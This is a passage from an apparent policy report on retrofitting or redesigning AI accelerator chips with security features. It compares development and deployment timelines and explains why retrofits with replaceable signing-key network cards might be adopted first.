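| Firmware update | Faster than new hardware | Needs the chip maker's help and relies on the chip's existing protection |
| Added enclosure and network card | 2–4 years if integration is straightforward | Easier to separate from the accelerator |
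| Security built into new accelerators | 3.7–7.9 years | Can't protect chips already sold |

The last estimate is that changing the leading chip designs would take one to four years, and that the new chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace older ones in frontier AI work. CNAS similarly estimated in January 2024 that development would take 18 months to four years. Citing the same research, Ansari adds four years for the chips to become sufficiently widespread, for a total of 5½ to 8 years.

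Several parts of the problem have become easier since 2024. Asad and Grunseid used Blackwell GPUs that encrypt the links between them, a feature the first H100 software did not support. Caliptra has gained post-quantum signatures, and Microsoft has begun putting an HSM in its new servers. These advances mostly protect keys and data from hostile software, but CNAS expected physical security to be the main technical challenge. The October 2025 key recovery exposed a physical weakness that Intel and AMD still regard as out of scope. In April 2026, Ansari noted that nobody had yet manufactured the FlexHEG design or Petrie's off-switch, or tested either one against physical attacks.

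The delay matters because governments can require new security features most easily while a few companies make nearly all advanced chips. Ansari describes a pessimistic case in which this leverage fades by about 2032 and an optimistic one in which it lasts until about 2036. Had development started in January 2024, the 5½-to-8-year estimate would have put secure chips into wide use between mid-2029 and early 2032. If it starts in January 2027, the range becomes mid-2032 to early 2035, which is too late in the pessimistic case. These dates are rough, but they are a reason to start with retrofits, which could be ready between 2029 and 2031 if work on them also starts in January 2027.

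Retrofitting would also make it easier to change algorithms. If a replaceable network card holds the passport's signing key, an operator can keep the accelerator and replace the card when the algorithm changes. The regulator would then need to inspect the swap and register the new card's key.
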